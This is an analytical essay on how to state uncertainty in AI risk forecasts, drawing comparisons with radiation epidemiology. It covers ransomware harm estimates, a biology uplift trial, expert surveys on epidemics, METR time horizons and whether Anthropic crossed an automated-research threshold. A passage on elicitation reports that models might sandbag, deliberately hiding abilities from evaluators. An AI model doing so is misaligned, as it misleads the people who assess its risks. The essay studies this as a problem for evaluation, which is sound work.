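To combine the estimates, the researchers fit a distribution to each one. They use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities, and stretched beta distributions for quantities. Each draw of the Monte Carlo simulation uses the distributions of one randomly chosen expert. In 100,000 draws from the simulated experts, the middle 90% of results for criminals using the best AI systems of October 2025 ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year.

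The table compares the ranges of the factors. The last column gives each factor's approximate share of the variance in the logarithm of the harm, calculated from the ratios assuming independent, lognormal errors.

| Factor, with AI | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15.1% | 34 | 45% |
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 58 | 16 | 27% |
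| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 588 | 8 | 16% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 | 13% |
| Total harm per year | $8.8 million | $1,749 million | 199 | |

The chance of success contributes more to the uncertainty than any other factor, but its share is less than half, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that no single factor explains it. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the chance of success comes from three steps: getting into the network, running malicious code, and gaining administrator rights.

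Multiplying the most likely values with AI gives about $260 million, an uplift of about 2.5 over the baseline, which is calculated the same way. Most of that uplift comes from the chance of success, which rises from 6.4% to 11%. The most likely total in the simulation is $103 million, almost exactly the same as the baseline, but this doesn't mean that AI makes no difference. The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, which can be very different from the product of most likely values when distributions are lopsided.

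A more serious problem with the interval is that the number of gangs has a narrower range, as a ratio, with AI than without it. Without AI, the range was 1 to 40, a ratio of 40. With AI, the ratio is only 16. The number with AI is the baseline multiplied by an uncertain uplift, so it should be more uncertain than the baseline unless the two errors offset each other. The simulated experts were told the baseline's range and then gave narrower ones. Using a ratio of 40 for the number with AI, with no uncertainty added for the uplift, would widen the interval for total harm from 200-fold to about 350-fold.

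Narrow ranges can reverse the apparent effect of AI. In two of the nine scenarios, the model's expected harm was lower with AI than without it. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts believed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges were too narrow and symmetrical. Suppose a lognormal baseline has a median of 1 and a 95% interval from 0.1 to 10. Its long upper tail gives it a mean of 2.0. If an estimator then raises the median to 1.2 to account for AI, but narrows the interval to a factor of 3 either way, the mean falls to 1.4. Expected harm seems to drop by 30%, although the estimator thinks AI makes attacks worse.

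All these figures are for average annual harm. Rare disasters could make a single year far worse, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling them separately because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average. The calculation assumes that defenders don't respond to AI and that developers' safeguards don't keep criminals from using it. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

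### When the errors are shared

Suppose an analyst knows a baseline to within a factor of 3 and an uplift to within a factor of 2. If the errors are independent and lognormal, they add in quadrature on a log scale, like the relative errors in the LEAR:

√[(ln 3)² + (ln 2)²] = 1.30, and e^1.30 ≈ 3.7

The analyst then knows the harm to within a factor of about 3.7. If both errors always went in the same direction, the factor would be 3 × 2 = 6. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it would be 4.8.

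Correlated errors are plausible when the same people estimate both the baseline and the uplift. Security specialists who mostly work on successful attacks may overestimate both how often attacks succeed and how much AI would improve them. The correlation could also be negative. Someone who underrates today's criminals would set the baseline too low and the uplift too high, because they would see more room for AI to help. The two errors would then partly cancel.

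Correlation matters more when there are more factors. Applying the independent-error rule to the four ransomware ratios gives a total range of about 200-fold, which almost exactly matches the simulation's result, so the simulation must contain little net correlation between the factors. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.2, the range would be about 740-fold, and at 0.5 it would be about 3,600-fold.

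The researchers tried to allow for correlation. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. But this only accounts for differences between the experts. If all of them overrate hacking puzzles as a guide to real attacks, every draw will be too high. The human experts saw the same baseline and discussed their answers, and the five simulated experts were all the same language model.

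Consulting more experts does not remove an error they share. Suppose nine experts each know an uplift to within a factor of 2, and an analyst averages their estimates on a log scale. If their errors are independent, the average is good to within a factor of 1.26. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is good to within a factor of 1.7, and an unlimited number of experts would improve that only to 1.6.

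### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

A randomized trial can measure some kinds of uplift directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks like those needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to have only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

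Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference is not statistically significant.

There may still have been an uplift. The interval includes both AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI more than doubling it. Only nine people succeeded, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, the chance of exactly that split is about 24%. If AI doubled the success rate, about two thirds of the successes should be in the AI group, and the chance of exactly four is about 10%. So the result favors no effect over a doubling by about 2.5 to 1, which would barely change the mind of someone who had good reason to expect an effect.

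The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. Participants with AI also got further through the work, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The pooled analysis deserves somewhat less weight than the main result because it was chosen after the researchers saw how few people had finished, but it makes much better use of the evidence.

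Even with a narrower interval, it would be a mistake to multiply a baseline risk of bioterrorism by 1.42. The participants were mostly undergraduates working on separate, simplified tasks with supplied materials. A terrorist group might have more time and skill, but would also have to obtain the materials and combine the steps. The trial measured AI's effect on the chance of success, not on how many people would try. The AI models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

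### Asking experts about epidemics

No trial can measure how much AI changes the risk of an epidemic, so the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities.

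One of these capabilities was matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the forecasters didn't expect AI to beat humans at this until after 2030, but it already had. This affects how to read the 0.3%, since someone who underestimates what AI can already do will count some present risk as future risk.

The fivefold increase is a ratio of medians. The expert in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the other, so it doesn't follow that the median expert thought AI would multiply the risk by five. The medians also hide wide disagreement. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, or from one such outbreak in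 20,000 years to one in a century.

The same people had predicted the results of the novice trial. Their median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it, an uplift of more than 2. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. When Parry and colleagues told the respondents the real results, 26 of the 65 who took the second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

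Parry and colleagues also asked what the respondents would think if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The median outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%. So a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would increase the risk by a factor of only about 2.3. This makes sense if AI help for novices affects only part of the baseline. If s is the share of the risk that would rise in proportion to the uplift U, then

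risk = baseline × [(1 − s) + s × U]

With U = 5, an increase by a factor of 2.3 implies that s is about a third. The rest of the risk would come from sources such as laboratory accidents, which the question also covered, and skilled people who need less help. The medians may not match any one respondent's reasoning, but the formula shows why an analyst shouldn't multiply the whole baseline by an uplift measured in one group.

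The answers were much closer together in the second survey. By then the respondents had seen both the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The results are a good reason for opinions to converge, but seeing each other's forecasts can make a group agree without making it more accurate. In either case, the spread of the answers measures how much the respondents disagree, and respondents who agree closely can all be wrong.

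### Harms that have never happened

The multiplication fails when the baseline is zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If no amateurs try this today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. An analyst would have to estimate the number of future attacks directly and add it to the total. Radiation analysts face a similar choice between relative transport, which multiplies a baseline risk, and absolute transport, which adds to it.

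But the absence of an event does not prove that its rate is zero. If an event happens at random at an average rate of λ times a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n years without an event the upper 95% bound on the rate is

λ ≤ 3/n

If a kind of attack hasn't happened in fifty years, the upper bound on its rate is 0.06 a year, or about one attack every 17 years. The lower bound is zero, and the data don't provide a useful best estimate in between. Bayesian analysts can calculate one, but it depends on the prior. A flat prior gives a mean of 0.02 a year, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.01.

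Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound of this sort. The bound is loose, since lowering it to the median expert's 0.3% a year would take 1,000 years without an event. Fifty years without an event also do little to settle the disagreement among the forecasters. The chance of seeing no event in that time would be 61% if the true risk were 1% a year, and 99.8% if it were 0.005%. For human-caused epidemics in general, people don't even agree that the count is zero, because the origin of Covid-19 is disputed.

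The bound assumes that the rate has been constant. Suppose it was constant for 46 years and AI then multiplied it by U for the last four. The expected number of events over the whole period is λ × (46 + 4U), where λ is the old rate. If nothing has happened, the upper bound on the present rate is

3U / (46 + 4U)

| Uplift in the last four years | Upper bound on the present rate (events a year) |
|---|---|
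| 1 (no change) | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.48 |
| No assumption about the uplift | 0.75 |

The last row uses only the four years with AI. The 46 earlier years lower the bound only if the analyst can put an upper limit on the uplift by other means, such as trials or expert judgment.

The record is even less useful when the rate keeps rising. If the rate doubles every year, the expected number of events in the coming year equals the expected total for all previous years. A record with no events would then be compatible, at the 95% level, with up to three expected events in the coming year.

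## Which assumptions behind radiation intervals fail for AI?

An interval around a LEAR relies on several assumptions. The cohort must include many independent deaths. Radon's effect on the lungs must stay the same during the study, and studying the miners must not change it. A WLM must always mean the same thing, and the risk found in miners must apply to other people. Radiation data meet these conditions only roughly, and AI data violate all of them to some degree. Some violations make an interval too narrow, and others put it in the wrong place.

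### Enough independent events

Sommer and colleagues could use a normal approximation for the full Wismut cohort because it had 4,329 lung cancer deaths, and those deaths were nearly independent of one another. With only 663 deaths and too many parameters, the same method gave an impossible negative risk.

In a trend of AI capabilities, each model is one data point. The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks but only 12 models, released over six years. Adding tasks makes the estimate of each model's horizon more precise but doesn't add points to the trend. Even if the 12 models were independent, a normal approximation would make the interval for the growth rate about 12% too narrow.

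The models are not independent. Developers build on their earlier models and copy each other's methods, so models released around the same time tend to fall on the same side of the trend. If neighboring models' deviations have a correlation of ρ, which fades for models further apart, then n models carry about as much information about the trend as

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 33 models that METR had scored by January 2026 count as 11, and the original 12 count as four. The interval for the growth rate should then be about 1.7 times as wide as the usual formula gives. For catastrophic harm there may be no events at all, in which case the data provide only an upper bound.

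### A response that stays fixed

Radiation epidemiologists can combine deaths from 1970 and 2018 because a given exposure to radon affects lung tissue the same way in both years. But AI tools can change completely in less time than it takes to run a study.

METR ran two experiments with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first experiment, AI slowed the programmers down. METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer tools and more people.

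| Programmers | Start of experiment | Change in time per task with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Five more years of data cut the estimate for the later Wismut miners by a third, and the new value was a better estimate of the same risk. METR's estimates for early and late 2025, by contrast, could both be right, because the tools had changed. The first interval may have described early 2025 well, but it was out of date within a year. Anyone who applied it to 2026 would probably have been wrong even about whether AI helped or hurt.

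Better AI tools also undermined the repeat study. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, a problem METR had worsened by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some worked on other things while their AI agents ran, so their recorded times were unreliable.

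Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six out of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 26%. If programmers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps most from the study, the measured saving drops to 20%, and recruiting more programmers only narrows the interval around 20%. METR considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on the real speedup, but the intervals don't account for this bias.

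Analysts can try to allow for change by projecting a trend. In late 2025, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It also projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models in April 2026, using the 97.5th percentile of its simulations, and said that its method assumed no break in the trend. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. This central estimate was close to what METR had called a worst case, though it does not refute the projection, because it was for another company's model and used a newer set of tasks.

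### A defined unit of exposure

One WLM is a fixed amount of exposure, so a miner with 100 WLM had twice the exposure of a miner with 50.

AI capability has no such unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Suppose one model raises the success rate on a test from 50% to 75%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. The gain shrank from 25 percentage points to five, but both models halved the number of failures. The first model tripled the odds of success, and the second roughly doubled them. Whether progress slowed depends on which measure the analyst chooses, and adding test questions wouldn't settle that choice.

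The time horizon avoids part of this problem because an hour of human work is a real unit. But an hour of work does not always represent the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths in which a slightly better model would have a much longer horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR also mentions an OpenAI result on a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of success. Kwa doesn't know why, since price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

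This failure does not bias an interval in any particular direction. An interval for the horizon can be accurate in hours and still be of little use for judging danger, because nobody knows how much danger each doubling adds. In the miners' ERR equation, the slope β relates exposure to risk, but AI forecasts have no equivalent for relating the horizon to danger.

### From benchmarks to real work

For stomach cancer in American men, the choice between relative and absolute transport changed the BEIR VII risk estimate by a factor of 11. The gap between AI benchmarks and ordinary work may be even larger.

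OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. On METR's own tasks, the best models could reportedly do a week of work.

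Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into METR horizons and compared them with the companies' internal horizons for matching models. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models in September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and implies that the internal figure was about 12 minutes. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has risen much more slowly than forecast.

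The result depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon had barely changed. The growth in the 50% horizon is equivalent to doubling every five months, not far from METR's pace. These calculations are rough because two figures are just enough to determine each curve and the 80% horizon lies far below both. But they suggest that the internal data contradict the level of the benchmark trend more clearly than its growth.

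One of the three objections in Naam's post is that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure. Converting the index into a horizon adds error, but my rough figures above do not depend on that conversion and still show a large gap.

Another explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google, whereas METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. But a lead for Anthropic cannot explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than their benchmark scores suggest.

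The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible for any agent working alone, perhaps because they need information that only the researcher has. Such tasks could greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as OpenAI's October figures, which gives it an 80% horizon of about five hours. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to about 36 minutes, while the 50% horizon only falls to 23 hours. If more than 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon. But almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks would have to be impossible to bring this model's success rate on them down to 46%.

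OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish without intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that earlier in 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. METR writes its tasks so that nobody has to step in. Part of Naam's gap therefore comes from comparing two definitions of success. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

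An interval around a time horizon measured on benchmarks is still probably centered too high for ordinary work. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, because agents that could solve hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR (2026) later added that agents may do well on textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use.

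Some uses also need much more than 50% reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that there are no data on horizons at 95% or 99% success. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. But the benchmark may be a better guide to misuse, because a criminal who can try a thousand targets and ignore the failures may need only a low success rate.

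### Models that react to measurement

A miner's lungs respond to radon in the same way whether or not an epidemiologist is watching. An AI model's score depends on how the evaluator tests it. Drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, takes good instructions, suitable software and enough computing power. The evaluator can only try some of the possible methods, so

best success rate found ≤ best success rate possible

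Apart from chance and cheating, weak elicitation can therefore only make a model look less capable than it is.

The software alone can make a large difference to the estimate. METR's usual software gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex software and a slightly different set of tasks, the estimate was under an hour. An evaluator who had tried only Codex would have put an interval around a figure less than half as large. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt and found little benefit beyond five million, so computing power probably did not limit the model's performance.

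Faulty tasks also lower the estimated horizon. Leaving out seven tasks that METR thought were broken or unfair raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had looked for faults only among failed attempts, which biases this correction upward.

A model might also hide its abilities deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. METR found no sign of this in the model's written reasoning, but described its evidence as weak. METR also relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, which it did not verify, that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities and that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

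A one-sided error should move an interval as well as widen it. The EPA did this when it corrected for wrong diagnoses, using a factor that averaged 1.2 instead of 1. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 1.25 to about 5.8 hours. Suppose an analyst thinks better elicitation would multiply the horizon by between 1 and 3, with all values equally likely on a log scale. The center would then move from 2.7 to about 4.7 hours, and the interval would become roughly 1.7 to 12.6 hours.

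Developers can push scores in the other direction by training for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the paper behind many of METR's tasks describes each of them, and that METR's graph relied on only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range. A company could make or buy training data for those kinds of task, even if it didn't intend to cheat. Kwa notes that developers can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning, so evaluators would need tasks more realistic than the companies' own to avoid overestimating real ability.

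These two biases do not cancel, so an analyst needs a separate allowance for each. Weak elicitation understates what a model can do, while training for the test widens the gap between its score and its usefulness elsewhere.

### Should forecasters use numbers at all?

Some critics think that numbers with such weak foundations mislead people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph looks rigorous but is based on unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of people. Forecasts that use the graph add more guesses, and readers may remember the predicted date but forget the assumptions behind it.

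In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe deep uncertainty as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of the outcomes. They recommend simulating a proposed policy in many possible futures, finding the ones where it fails, and revising it until it does tolerably well in most of them. A government could use this method to reject a safety plan that works only if the time horizon doubles no faster than every seven months, without deciding how likely that is. But someone still has to choose the futures, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it no weight.

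Verbal grades such as "likely" or "low confidence" avoid false precision, but people interpret them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, asked what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent an attack that does $1 billion of damage. A government that cares only about average costs should pay for it if the chance of an attack is above 1% a year. If it refuses, it is acting as though the chance is lower.

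Explicit numbers are also easier to correct. After the critic titotal and others found faults in the model behind *AI 2027*, fixing them moved one median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the model contained errors, but argues that using intuition with a model is better than using intuition alone. The 27-month change is a good reason to distrust the original date, but nobody could have corrected an unexplained hunch in this way.

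Forecasters can also score intervals once they know the outcome. One standard rule adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For a 60% interval, the penalty is five times how far the outcome falls outside it. Cotra gave a range of 15 to 40 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026. If the outcome is 35 hours, that range scores 25, and a more cautious range of 10 to 70 hours scores 60. If the outcome is 50 hours, Cotra's range scores 75 and the cautious one still scores 60. Over many forecasts, people score better when their intervals are as wide as their uncertainty warrants.

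For this reason, the case for numbers is strongest for quantities that someone will measure soon and repeatedly, such as next year's time horizon. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a forecaster who gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance each year and one who gives it 0.03% will both look right in almost every year. The critics also have a strong case on dates many doublings away, where the choice of growth curve matters more than the data.

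Imprecise probability is a compromise in which people state a range of probabilities instead of one. Daniel Ellsberg gave a reason for this in 1961. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. They treat a known chance differently from an unknown one, and a single number cannot express that difference.

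But ranges can lead to poor decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines two bets on the same event. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not, while the other wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. Yet someone whose probability runs from 10% to 80% could find reasons to decline each bet separately, and so miss that gain.

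A range can still be enough for a public decision. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%. If a life is valued at $10 million, such an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard that halved the risk for that year would be worth between $25 million and $5 billion. On this reckoning, a government should pay for the safeguard if it costs $10 million and refuse if it costs $10 billion. If it costs $500 million, the decision depends on where in the range the risk lies. Using only a median of 0.3% would make the safeguard look worthwhile at that price, but it would hide how much the respondents disagreed.

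## What should a forecast near a danger threshold report?

In November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's safety policy sets a capability threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, so the estimate fell almost exactly on it. Over about a week, Anthropic said that it might soon meet the threshold, that its newest model had not met it, and that the company had met it.

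### How METR made the estimate

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

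The calculation that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

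The choice of models also matters. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found that starting the faster trend one model earlier or later changed Anthropic's speedup from 1.86 to 4.28.

METR also based its overall judgement on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and they confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

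Anthropic redacted information from METR's assessment that it said could help other developers go faster: estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can argue about the 1.9 because they know what it measures and which assumptions change it, but they have to take the broader "about twice" largely on trust.

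### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, one way to meet the threshold for automated research is to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, or two years of progress in one. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend is therefore likely to accelerate further.

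Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. In an example from the policy, computing power and algorithms each improve 3-fold in a normal year, for a total of 9-fold. Two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still grows only 3-fold that year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this sort of calculation. If researchers' labor and the computing power for their experiments contribute equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the uplift to researchers must now be about 10. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12 in informal polls, which METR considered very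 loose evidence. An uplift of 2 per researcher would be far below the threshold.

METR did not call 1.3 to 3 a formal interval. If we treat it as one and assume a log-normal distribution, the median is √(1.3 × 3) = 1.97, and the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 48%. That chance is almost the same whether 1.3 to 3 is an 80%, 90% or 95% interval, because the threshold of 2 is so close to the median. The three rules in the next table give different answers.

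| Act when this figure reaches 2 | Figure in October 2026 | Result | Central estimate that would trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 3 | Act | 1.3 |
| Central estimate | 1.97, or "about 2" | Depends on rounding | 2.0 |
| Lower end of the interval | 1.3 | Do not act | 3.0 |

The last column assumes that the interval keeps the same relative width. A company that waits for the lower end of the interval to reach the threshold would then let progress reach about three times its old rate before acting.

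Anthropic's policy does not specify a percentile. "Observe or expect" most naturally refers to a central estimate, while "plausible" sets a much lower standard of proof for the cause. The baseline is also debatable. The rate of progress must double relative to the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If an earlier qualifying period was 20% faster, METR's factor of 2 becomes 1.67.

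Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a separate review, METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, but readers of the public version could not have known it was that close. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

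In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the November 9 and 10 statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Counting expected progress makes the threshold more cautious, because the company can cross it before anyone measures a doubling. But outsiders cannot see the forecast behind Anthropic's decision.

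Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Anthropic also plans to strengthen security, log its AI development more closely and test its models more thoroughly. It has committed to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

Anthropic also reworded this threshold in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, the threshold does not count as crossed if progress would have slowed without AI and AI only keeps it steady, even if that makes the rate double what it would have been without AI. Anthropic published the change, which it made because steady progress is weaker evidence of a runaway acceleration. But an interval is hard to compare with a threshold whose definition changes twice in the months before the estimate reaches it.

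### What laws and company policies ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring a full account of uncertainty. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. But the code allows risk estimates to be a word such as "moderate", and lets each company choose the size of its margin.

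California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It lets developers choose the thresholds and decide how to handle uncertainty.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a higher threshold than Anthropic's for AI that improves itself. One way to reach it is for a generation of progress to take a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gives no number; its threshold is whether AI has made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests below the critical level, which give some warning but don't determine how sure the company must be. Neither framework specifies a percentile.

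Companies have sometimes acted on the upper end of their uncertainty without describing it that way. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. By contrast, in August 2026 Anthropic's public position on automated research was that it had not reached a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

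Outside reviewers can catch evidence that is too weak for the conclusion. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of the argument relied on a survey of Anthropic's employees, and METR criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

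METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research. An interval around the survey result would not have fixed the report's problems, since a badly worded question gives a misleading answer however many people respond. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility at issue in November, that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

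### How readers respond to ranges

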